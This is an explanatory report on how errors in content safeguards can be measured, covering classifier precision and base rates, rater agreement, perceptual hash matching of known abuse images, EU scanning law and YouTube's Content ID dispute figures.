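# Which Harms AI Safeguards Can Check Mechanically and Which Need Contested Judgment

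## What it takes to check a harm decision

AI companies and online platforms screen much of what people upload, post and ask for, and much of this screening is automated. A safeguard is any measure that detects, blocks or limits harmful use of an AI system or platform. Each safeguard targets a harm category, a class of content or conduct such as harassment, child sexual abuse material or help with weapons. Safeguards often rely on a classifier, a model that scores how well a piece of content or a conversation fits the category. The operator then blocks anything above a chosen score or sends it to a human reviewer. Every such system makes mistakes. Anyone with access to the records could find them in some harm categories, but it is unclear what would count as finding one in others.

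When a platform flags an uploaded photograph as a copy of a known abuse image, its software has computed a short code from the photograph and found a match on a list, which analysts built from images they had already examined. Sexton (2026), of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles such lists, reduces the operation to one question in *Separating fact from fiction*: "is this number in the database". If someone disputes the flag, a checker can compare the photograph with the listed original to see whether they are the same picture, and a second checker will reach the same result.

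Harm is harder to check when an insult is between friends. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021), written for Meta, describes a woman who posts "hi slut" on another woman's profile. Close friends may take it as a joke, but the same words can do harm if they come from someone who is not a close friend, or from several people at once. A reviewer who sees only the post cannot tell which happened. Even if reviewers knew the whole history of the friendship, they might disagree. Some would say the word degrades its target in front of everyone who reads the page, however the two friends feel about it, and others would see no harm.

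Ground truth is the correct answer used to score a safeguard's decision. For the photograph, a checker obtains it by mechanical verification, a procedure fixed in advance that gives every competent checker the same answer. The insult may require contested judgment, a decision on which informed people disagree even when they see the same material. The check on the photograph still depends on an analyst's earlier decision that the original showed abuse, which every later match reuses.

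### Four questions

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from what the safeguard has to decide. Four questions recur:

- Is this the same item as a listed one? The platform asks this about the uploaded photograph, and a comparison settles it.
- Does it fit the written rule? Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the company's current policy text, prohibits attacks that use derogatory terms related to sexual activity, and gives the word in the friends' greeting as an example. Davis and Bhattacharyya explain that such terms break the rule regardless of intent. A reviewer who reads the rule that way can answer quickly, and the greeting comes down even if it hurt nobody.
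- Would it cause or enable harm? Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. The AI developer Anthropic points out, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that makers of live vaccines have to grow the very pathogen they want to prevent, so the topic of the request settles little. The answer depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available.
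- Who is doing it, with what permission and purpose? A tester whom a company has hired to probe its network and a thief probing the same network may type identical commands.

A single harm category can raise several of these. Sexton lists matching known abuse images, detecting new ones and detecting grooming as separate tools for separate purposes. A new image has no listed original, so somebody must judge it against a definition, and grooming depends partly on what an adult intends. Even a correct match can leave open who is responsible. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia dropped about 2,300 referrals at the outset because the suspects had committed no offence. Hijackers had posted abuse material from their accounts. Automated detection had flagged the posts, and a prosecutor had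 to read each referral to learn that the account holder was innocent.

### Why the correct answer may be missing

For many flagged items nobody holds the ground truth. Three different obstacles can stand in the way, and they call for different remedies.

Some questions about harm have factual answers, but the test that would settle them is too dangerous or too expensive to run. For example, the direct way to find out whether a model's instructions would produce a working pathogen is to follow them. Developers rely on indirect evidence instead. Anthropic used capability assessments, which indicated that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Such an assessment supports a general policy of caution, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular answer to a particular user would have mattered. Better indirect measures can narrow this gap because the question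 has a factual answer.

In other cases the deciding facts exist and are harmless to collect but lie outside the content, as with the friendship and the hijacked account. Meta handles part of this problem by acting on several kinds of attack on private adults, such as targeted cursing, only when the target reports the post. The report shows that the attention was unwelcome, which reviewers could not learn from the post alone. The need for such information also limits what Meta can count. The figures Davis and Bhattacharyya gave for how often people saw harassment included only violations that reviewers could recognise without it.

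The remaining obstacle is disagreement about the standard itself. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that some beliefs about hate speech are more widely accepted than others, but that "there is no single objective truth". More facts about a post do not resolve this disagreement. Someone has to choose a standard, and people who would have chosen a different one can still object to its results.

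It is easy to mistake other troubles for this one, because disagreement between raters has several causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement with error in it:

label = true answer for the item + difficulty of the item + habits of the rater + lapses of the moment

An ambiguous sentence can mislead every rater in the same direction. A rater without medical training may consistently get medical claims wrong, and a tired one may label the same claim differently on two occasions. A statistical model can treat all of these as errors around one true answer. On a contested question, the model has to change because the true answer may differ from rater to rater. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of which of the two models fits a given task better. The test is needed because a table of conflicting labels can look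 much the same in both cases.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why people disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They studied 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters marked a safe reply unsafe because the user had been offensive. They had misread the task, which was to judge the chatbot's replies, and clearer instructions would have helped. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject when it could have objected. The rule did not make clear whether deflection was good enough. Only disagreement that remains once the instructions and the rule are both clear is a conflict of values. Oesterling and colleagues admit that vague rules and value conflicts are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a vague rule usually has to take a side. Automated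 raters also disagree. When five language models labelled replies about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the replies.

### Counting errors

Where a ground truth is available, a safeguard's errors can be measured with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. To judge how far to trust a flag, a reviewer needs to know the safeguard's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Precision can't be calculated from the two error rates alone, because it also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

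Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 5,095 exchanges the classifier flags, only 95 are harmful, a precision of about 1.9%, or roughly one in 54. Precision is this low even though the classifier misses only 5% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only one in two thousand harmless ones.

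The example's false positive rate of 0.05% is a realistic order of magnitude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial run, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, whereas an earlier version had refused 0.38%. These are shares of all traffic, including any truly harmful exchanges, so they are not measured false positive rates. But when harm is as rare as in the example, nearly all flags have to be false, so the share of traffic flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 0.38% in the example would mean about 38,000 harmless exchanges flagged and a precision of a quarter of one per cent.

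The same classifier is more precise when harm is more common. Davis and Bhattacharyya report that in the third quarter of 2021, between 14 and 15 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were views of bullying or harassment. If harmful exchanges were that common in the example, the classifier's precision would be about 73%. A weaker detector can do badly even where harm is frequent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict misconduct, assumes that 8% of cases are bad, and at that rate more than half the flags from two of the models it covers were wrong. Psychologists call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. The effect matters for reading published results because developers often test detectors on sets that are half harmful and half harmless. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found that detectors of manipulative chatbot replies performed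 well under controlled conditions but poorly in more realistic ones. It also found that an auditor would face either a very large number of false alarms or many misses unless false positives were extremely rare.

False negatives are harder to count than false positives. Reviewers can read all 5,095 flagged exchanges in the example, but the five misses lie among almost 10 million others. Someone reading those at random would read about 2 million on average to find each miss. Wilde makes a related objection that scanning for uncatalogued abuse images has no "answer sheet". No one can assemble a representative sample of material that no one has identified, so Wilde argues that the scan's accuracy cannot be established beforehand, even in principle. Wilde has a point about misses, but the claim seems too strong for false positives, since an analyst can open a flagged image and judge it.

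Any doubt about the ground truth also applies to all these rates. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier flagging content outside the scope the company wrote for it. A vaccine researcher's question about a pathogen may fall inside that scope. Blocking it would then not count as a false positive, even if answering it would not have led to harm.

### Measuring agreement

Where no ground truth exists independently of human judgment, researchers usually have several people rate the same items and measure how far they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same label. It flatters them when most items are harmless, since two people who flag almost nothing will agree almost always. Kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula for two raters as

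κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each review the same 1,000 items and flag 100 as harmful, and 50 of those items are flagged by both. They agree on 900 items, the 50 that both flagged and the 850 that neither did, so raw agreement is 90%. If each had flagged a tenth of the items at random, both would have flagged 1% of the items (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would have flagged 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is the fairer figure because the raters agreed on only a third of the 150 items that either of them flagged.

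Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters' skill. If each rater had flagged 500 items, with 450 flags in common, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values across studies. Agreement also depends on which items are sampled. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the safe set but disagreed 163 times over posts that Bluesky had moderated. Most disagreements across the whole collection concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

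Comparisons within one study are safer, and they show how much raters' instructions matter. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.20. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using only a short definition, and reached 0.15. The third answered the same question as the second but with detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78. Detailed guidelines can therefore turn much of a contested judgment into a question of whether an item fits the text. Raters also agree more easily when a rule points to something visible. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), raters sorting climate claims agreed well on whether a post called sea level rise exaggerated, and less well on labels that required them to interpret a post's point.

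High agreement does not make the raters right. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give a classroom example in *Modernizing Ground Truth*. If researchers define a pupil's engagement as raising a hand, raters will agree almost perfectly and will all miss the pupils who follow closely but keep quiet. Similarly, the kappa of 0.78 on hate speech is good evidence that 20 people applied one set of guidelines consistently. Equally detailed guidelines written by someone with different views might have produced the same kappa with many of the labels reversed.

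## Matching known child abuse images

Of all harm decisions, recognising a copy of a known abuse image comes closest to mechanical verification. Platforms have done it on a large scale since Microsoft and Dartmouth College created PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, in 2009. They use similar methods against pirated works and intimate images shared without consent. A match takes five steps:

1. Trained reviewers look at an image and confirm that it shows child sexual abuse.
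2. Software computes a short code from the image, called a hash, and the reviewers' organisation adds the hash to a list.
3. A platform that uses the list computes a hash for each image that a user uploads.
4. The platform's software measures the distance between the new hash and those on the list. If a distance falls below a chosen threshold, the upload counts as a match.
5. A moderator looks at the match, or the platform reports it straight away. US companies report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

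The hashing and the comparison are mechanical. Sexton argues that when an upload's hash is in the database, "we know" that the upload shows a child being abused. That follows only if the reviewers judged the original correctly and the upload is the same picture, and either condition can fail.

### How software compares two pictures

Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies of a file. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper by the British communications regulator, explains that changing one pixel of an image gives it an entirely different hash. Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly identical. But anyone can defeat the check by saving the picture again at a slightly lower quality.

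A perceptual hash is a short code computed so that similar-looking images get similar codes. In Ofcom's simplified example, software converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of 25 squares. It then gives each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average. The 25 digits are the hash. Resaving the picture might change a digit or two, so a platform has to accept near matches as well as exact ones.

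Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together its likely workings. The software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block it records four numbers between 0 and 255, which measure how sharply the brightness changes in each direction. The hash is the resulting row of 144 numbers, or 1,152 bits. The usual distance between two hashes x and y is

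d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²)

Two hashes that differ by 12.5 in every position are 150 apart. Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold. Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, since a higher one catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

Unrelated pictures can match because the hash describes the layout of light and dark, not what the picture shows. Ofcom gives the example that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

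### Who decides what goes on a list

If a picture is listed by mistake, the software will match it just as reliably on every platform that uses the list. Until recently, little was known about the quality of these listings. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts and compares five organisations that maintain lists of harmful material. Two of them require three reviewers to agree before they list an item. A third dropped from three reviewers to two because its own evaluation found that the third reviewer added little. A fourth varies the number with the difficulty of the image, and the fifth lets member organisations add hashes directly if the material meets shared criteria. The lists also differ in scope. The narrowest includes only severe abuse of real children under 13, while others cover all minors, so their reviewers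 must tell a 17-year-old from an adult.

Rottier and colleagues then tested how well experts agree. Two Dutch police reviewers who classify such material daily labelled 2,031 images and videos as child abuse material, animal pornography or other. When neither could see earlier votes, they agreed on 89.4% of the files, with a kappa of 0.67. When they could, agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.89. Some of that gain may come from reviewers following each other, as the researchers warn, so agreement without sight of earlier votes is the better measure of how clear the material is.

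The reviewers later discussed 49 of the items they had disagreed on. They had often found age hard to judge, especially in blurry pictures, and one reviewer had relied on a child's teeth to judge it. They also differed over whether a pose was sexual or playful. The most common reason for disagreement was that one reviewer had recognised an image as part of a known series. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks innocent can count as abuse material if another picture in its series shows explicit abuse. A platform moderator who checks a match to such a picture may see nothing illegal in it and wrongly reject the match.

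These disagreements do not measure the lists' error rate, because the police sample included items that no organisation would have listed. Where an organisation requires three matching votes, disputed items stay in a queue, so disagreement mostly keeps items off the list. The best evidence on wrong entries is an audit of NCMEC's own list by Concentrix (2024), an outsourcing company with experience of content moderation. Its staff reviewed each of the list's 538,922 images and videos twice and disputed 59, about one in 9,000. They judged that 50 did not meet the US legal definition and that another five were cartoons outside it. Two files would not play, and in two more the staff could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

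The result is reassuring, though the audit had weaknesses. The auditors knew NCMEC's decision on each item before they agreed or disagreed with it, and the Dutch reviewers agreed more when they knew the earlier vote. The auditors also worked fast. Nine people completed more than a million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40 to 65% of their working time on them. On eight-hour days, that allows roughly four to six seconds per review, and 60% of the items were videos. Concentrix called the audit the first of any such list. It did not cover the other hash-sharing schemes that NCMEC hosts, which, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, include some through which platforms exchange hashes with each other.

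### How often different faces match

The most thorough independent test of the matching step is *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, a tool Apple introduced in 2021 to find known abuse images in its customers' photo libraries. NeuralHash uses a neural network to compute a 96-bit hash. The researchers had no access to abuse images, so they used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, reasoning that faces are common both in abuse images and on people's phones.

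The researchers compared every photograph with every other, about 20 billion pairs, and examined the pairs that matched. They counted a match as correct if the two pictures were identical or nearly so and as false if they clearly differed, and decided unclear cases in the software's favor. They identified at least 4,629 photographs that should have matched another, which let them estimate how many true duplicates each tool missed.

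| | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | NeuralHash, identical hashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 1 | 32 | 12 |
| True duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% | 64.7% |
| Effective hash length | 34.2 bits | 29.2 bits | 30.7 bits |
| Chance that two different faces match | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Faces with a false match in a pool of 1 million | 0.005% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
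| In a pool of 10 million | 0.05% | 1.6% | 0.55% |
| In a pool of 100 million | 0.51% | 16.1% | 5.46% |

Blurring made NeuralHash worse. It produced 270 false matches when faces were heavily blurred. Neither tool produced any false matches in a separate set of photographs without people.

The effective hash length is a way of expressing how much a hash really distinguishes. An ideal hash of n bits would assign codes at random, so two different pictures would share a code once in 2ⁿ pairs. In a pool of N different pictures, the expected number that share a code with at least one other picture is

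q = N × (1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(N−1))

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took q from their experiment and solved for n. At a threshold of 150, the single false match involved two pictures, so q is 2. N is 197,970, the number of pictures left after they removed duplicates. This gives an n of 34.2 bits, although a PhotoDNA hash has 1,152. The difference comes partly from accepting near matches and partly from the pictures themselves. Portraits tend to have a bright oval in the middle, so many parts of the hash vary little or vary together. In NeuralHash, 30 of the 96 bits leaned strongly towards 0 or 1 for ordinary faces, and none did for pictures without people. The researchers then kept this n and put larger values of N into the formula to get the estimates for bigger pools.

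Those estimates count matches among all the pictures in a pool, but a platform compares uploads with a fixed list, not with each other. For a list of L pictures, the chance that an innocent upload matches something is roughly L/2ⁿ, however many uploads the platform receives. The figure of 0.51% for 100 million pictures therefore applies to a list of 100 million, not to a platform with 100 million uploads. Rottier and colleagues report that three of the databases they studied hold between 2 and 10 million items. If all those items were portraits like the celebrities', an estimated 0.01% to 0.05% of innocent portraits would falsely match at a threshold of 150, and 0.3% to 1.6% at 175.

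The true rates are probably lower, since neither real lists nor real uploads consist only of frontal portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that abuse material may give somewhat lower error rates. They asked organisations that hold such material to help test this, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. The estimate for a threshold of 150 is based on only one false match, so repeating the experiment with other faces could easily produce none or three. The estimate for 175 is much more reliable because it is based on 32 false matches.

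The figures for missed duplicates have a different weakness, because the researchers counted as duplicates some pictures with a different colour filter and some taken in nearly the same pose. The second kind are separate photographs, which a tool for finding copies might reasonably be expected to miss. Steinebach altered 2,000 photographs and tested whether PhotoDNA still recognised them. At a threshold of 150 it matched about 98.7% of the copies he had compressed or resized, and at 175 about 99.5%. But when he cropped nine rows and columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, only 16% matched at 150, and when he cropped 19, none did. The number of copies a platform misses therefore depends heavily on how people alter the pictures before uploading them.

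Steinebach also found no false matches at these thresholds, which is consistent with the later study because his test was small. His largest test compared 600 photographs with a set of 160,000, or about 96 million pairs, too few to expect a false match at a rate of one in 20 billion.

### The claim of one in 50 billion

Official documents give a far lower error rate. In 2023 the European Commission told the EU's legislators that, in testing, PhotoDNA's false positive rate was no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. Farid did not explain in that testimony how the number was obtained. The same number appears as a design target in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed.

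Whether the celebrity faces refute the claim depends on whether the claimed rate is per comparison or per image. If it means one false match in 50 billion comparisons, the result at a threshold of 150 is compatible with it, since 20 billion comparisons would then produce a false match about a third of the time. At a threshold of 175, the false match rate for faces is about 80 times the claimed rate. The 2008 requirement, however, refers to images, and a scan compares each uploaded image with millions of others. Even a tool that erred only once in 50 billion comparisons would wrongly match one innocent image in 25,000 against a list of 2 million. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read the claim as a rate per image and conclude that PhotoDNA misses its target by many orders of magnitude. On that reading they are right, and the Commission's figure is of very little use to legislators for estimating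 how many innocent users a scan would flag.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. Microsoft entered what the researchers call constructive discussions with them about fixing the shortcomings. The researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. They describe their exact false matches in NeuralHash as the first without tampering, but Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had reported two such pairs in a public photo collection five years earlier.

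Deliberate false matches are easier to produce. Soon after Apple released NeuralHash, other researchers showed that they could alter a harmless picture until it had the same hash as a chosen target. Someone could plant such an innocent-looking picture in another person's library to make the system flag it.

### What happens after a match

A false match leads to an accusation only if the platform acts on it. Apple claimed that its system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year, and a weak hash does not by itself disprove this. Apple's engineers said publicly that the system would do nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Suppose one innocent photograph in 2,000 matches something on the list, and a user stores 10,000 photographs. Such a user would have five false matches on average, so a rule that acts on the first match would flag almost every such account.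 If false matches were independent, fewer than one such account in a trillion would reach 30.

False matches are unlikely to be fully independent. Parents take many nearly identical photographs of the same child, and Steinebach found that PhotoDNA gives similar hashes to pictures from one series. If the hash of one picture is close to a listed hash, the hashes of the others may be too. The threshold also limits detection, since someone with 25 known abuse images would stay below it. Apple withdrew its plan after criticism over privacy and security, though NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

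Human review can remove most matching errors, because a moderator can see at a glance that a celebrity portrait is not an abuse image. Many companies review their matches this way, according to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, which collects technology companies' accounts of how they find child sexual abuse material. Whether this is practical depends on the number of false matches. If one innocent portrait in 10,000 matched, moderators at a platform receiving 100 million portraits a day would have to clear 10,000 false matches daily, looking at a stranger's private picture each time.

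Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider this in line with their own estimates, but the figures are hard to compare. Meta's rate omits errors affecting users who never appealed, and it does not measure the share of all innocent uploads that the software flagged.

### Images that no list contains

Hash matching can find only images that somebody has already found and listed. It therefore misses newly made abuse images and most AI-generated ones, since a generator can produce any number of pictures that are not copies of one another. The Internet Watch Foundation announced in March 2026 that AI-generated abuse material had reached a record high, according to a headline on its *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online*. Once reviewers confirm a generated image, they can list it to stop its further spread, if the list accepts such material.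 If a list is restricted to real children, its reviewers must first work out whether the child in the image exists.

Companies use classifiers to find unlisted images. In the Tech Coalition's 2023 survey, 57% of member companies used at least one, compared with 89% that used hash matching for images. People are supposed to confirm what the classifier flags before the company reports it. The confirmed image can then go on a list, so later uploads of it can be matched without another human judgment.

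That first judgment involves the same questions about age, pose and context that divided the Dutch reviewers. A classifier trained on people's labels also learns from those disagreements. Its misses are hard to measure because, as Wilde objected, no representative sample exists.

Anthropic counts the two kinds of detection separately. In Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026:

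| Source of report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |

The three rows add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254 in the total. Hash matching produced about 84% of the total and the classifier about 13%. These shares depend on what each tool can catch as well as what users upload, so they do not measure how much new material went undetected. Anthropic also does not publish how often either tool was wrong.

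Even a correct report may not concern an abuser. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) argues that statistics on abuse material overstate the harm to children because they count all of it alike. Teenagers who send each other sexual pictures of themselves may break the law, and companies report them along with adults who trade abuse material.

In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that a father had photographed his naked toddler for a doctor and that Google had flagged him as a criminal. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite the case in their discussion of false matches, but it illustrates a different kind of error. The father had just taken the photographs, so they were not copies of anything on a list. They were innocent because they were meant for a doctor, and neither a better hash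 nor a longer look at the images would have revealed that.

### Scanning under EU law

EU law now treats known and new material differently. Privacy rules protect the confidentiality of messages, so companies that scan them voluntarily need an exemption. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026 after legislators failed to agree on an extension. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) describes the resulting legal gap. A new exemption, Regulation 2026/1881, followed in late July and applies until 3 April 2028.

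The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) permits, but does not require, companies to scan messages and webmail for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. It excludes audio and all end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the sender and recipient can read. A person must confirm previously unidentified material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The regulation does not require this for matches to known images, though it requires human oversight of the scanning in general. Legislators have thus accepted a hash match as sufficient grounds for a report, which places considerable trust in the lists and in the companies' choice of threshold.

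The regulation may also produce better evidence. Companies that rely on it must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology within six months of the regulation entering into force, and every January after that. They do not have to report how much material each technology misses. If they report false positives in a comparable form, outsiders will be able to check the claims about PhotoDNA against real traffic for the first time.

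*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent rules. At the end of November they still disagreed over whether companies may keep scanning for new material and grooming, and whether detection should be limited to specific targets and need a judge's approval. Their next meeting is due on 8 December 2026.

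## Matching copyrighted works and intimate images

When software correctly matches an upload to a song, film or intimate photograph of an adult, the upload may still be lawful. The uploader may have a licence or be quoting the work in a review, or the person in the photograph may have agreed to its publication. By contrast, no licence or consent can make it lawful to share a known abuse image, so a correct match is almost enough to decide the case.

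### How Content ID acts on a match

YouTube looks for copyrighted music and video with a system called Content ID, which automatically compares uploads with reference files that rightsholders supply of their works. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video. The rightsholder can block the video, or leave it up and either track its viewing figures or collect its advertising income. Rightsholders chose the income for over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A claim usually affects only the video, as YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains. A copyright removal request is a separate legal step that takes the video down and can put a strike on the uploader's account.

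Even a correct match can produce a wrong claim if the reference file contains something the claimant does not own. In its copyright transparency report for the second half of 2023, YouTube describes a news channel that submitted a reference file containing public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other news channels that used the footage, and against NASA itself. Similarly, if a talk show submits a whole episode that includes a clip from a guest's new film, the system may claim the filmmaker's own upload. YouTube looks for such files and releases the resulting claims when it removes one. It also restricts access to Content ID, which only 4,454 rightsholders used in 2025.

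An uploader who objects to a claim can go through four stages:

1. The uploader disputes the claim. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate it, and the claim lapses if the claimant does not answer.
2. The uploader appeals against a reinstated claim. The claimant then has seven days to release it or file a formal removal request.
3. If the claimant files a valid request, YouTube takes the video down, unless the uploader cancels the appeal or deletes the video first.
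4. The uploader files a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. If YouTube accepts it, the claimant has 10 business days to show that it has started legal action. Otherwise the video goes back up.

The claimant, who has an interest in the result, decides the first two stages. YouTube checks the paperwork at the later stages but says it can't determine who owns a work or whether an uploader has a valid licence. Those facts aren't in the video, but a contract might settle them if both parties produced their documents.

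### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

Over 99% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023 came from automated detection, YouTube reports. Uploaders dispute very few of them, but win most of the disputes they start:

| | July–December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims disputed | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Disputes won by the uploader | 66.4% | 67.4% |
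| Appeals won by the uploader | 54.3% | 75% |
| Claims that led to a counter-notification | 2,996 | 10,698 |
| Counter-notifications that led to a lawsuit | under 1% | under 1% |

The published figures, including a dispute rate of 0.51%, do not establish how many claims are wrong, because people who receive a wrong claim may not dispute it. If nearly all of them did, at least 99% of claims would be right. But if only one in 20 did, and nobody disputed a correct claim, about 10% of claims would be wrong, or some 250 million in 2025.

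Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. Many lose little, since the video usually stays up and may never have earned much. YouTube also warns uploaders of a likely claim before they publish, so some cut material they had a right to use, and no dispute appears in the figures. Others may not know whether they have a good defence. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which examines how software might help people assess copyright defences, describes creators without lawyers who censor themselves for this reason. When YouTube published its first figures in 2021, EFF, a US digital rights group, objected that dissatisfied creators cannot leave in protest because they have no comparable platform to move to.

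Persisting with a dispute also becomes riskier at each stage. In the second half of 2023, uploaders who lost a dispute appealed in only 6% of cases. Of the appeals that failed, 84% ended with the uploader cancelling the appeal or deleting the video, which avoids a strike. Uploaders seem more willing to object when they have more to lose. In 2025 they contested 9.9% of removals made through YouTube's public web form, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of that gap may come from worse requests, because anyone can use the form.

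The uploaders' success rate isn't a good measure of error either. An uploader wins a dispute when the claimant releases the claim or fails to reply within 30 days, and a claimant may let a valid claim go because it is worth too little to defend. Only a court can decide authoritatively whether a claim is valid, and very few disputes reach one. The 2025 figures imply at most about 107 lawsuits, or one for every 23 million claims.

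Testing the system with videos whose status is known avoids these problems. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They judged the matching technology to be advanced and attributed the wrong flags to copyright trolls, people who profit from claims they have no right to make. The misses affected independent labels more than major ones, which used the system more effectively. They traced both problems mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access to the system.

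These percentages describe videos that the researchers chose to upload. Ordinary uploads contain a different mix of works, so the results do not show that 45% of all claims are wrong. Still, they are much better evidence of error than the dispute rate, and they strongly suggest that wrong claims are more common than disputes.

### What a match cannot show about fair use and parody

The US doctrine of fair use permits some uses of a work without permission, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. A match identifies the work and can help measure how much of it appears in the upload, but it doesn't show the purpose of the use or its effect on the market. YouTube describes a removal request from a company over a video that used excerpts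 from its commercial to criticise its business practices. The software would find the same match if someone uploaded those excerpts only to collect views.

In 2015, a US appeals court ruled that rightsholders must consider fair use before demanding a removal. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes enforcement of this duty as weak. YouTube sometimes asks claimants to confirm that they have done so, and leaves the video up if they do not answer adequately. This happened to 0.42% of the requests made through its public form in the second half of 2023.

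European law has exceptions for quotation, parody and pastiche, which can be just as hard to apply. In 1997 the makers of the song "Nur mir" looped about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. The source of the sample is known, yet the lawsuit over it has gone on for more than 20 years. In *Pelham (Concept of ‘pastiche’)* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that pastiche covers works that borrow from an existing one, differ noticeably from it and engage with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue. Tribute, humour and imitation of a style can all qualify. The German courts must now apply that test to "Nur mir".

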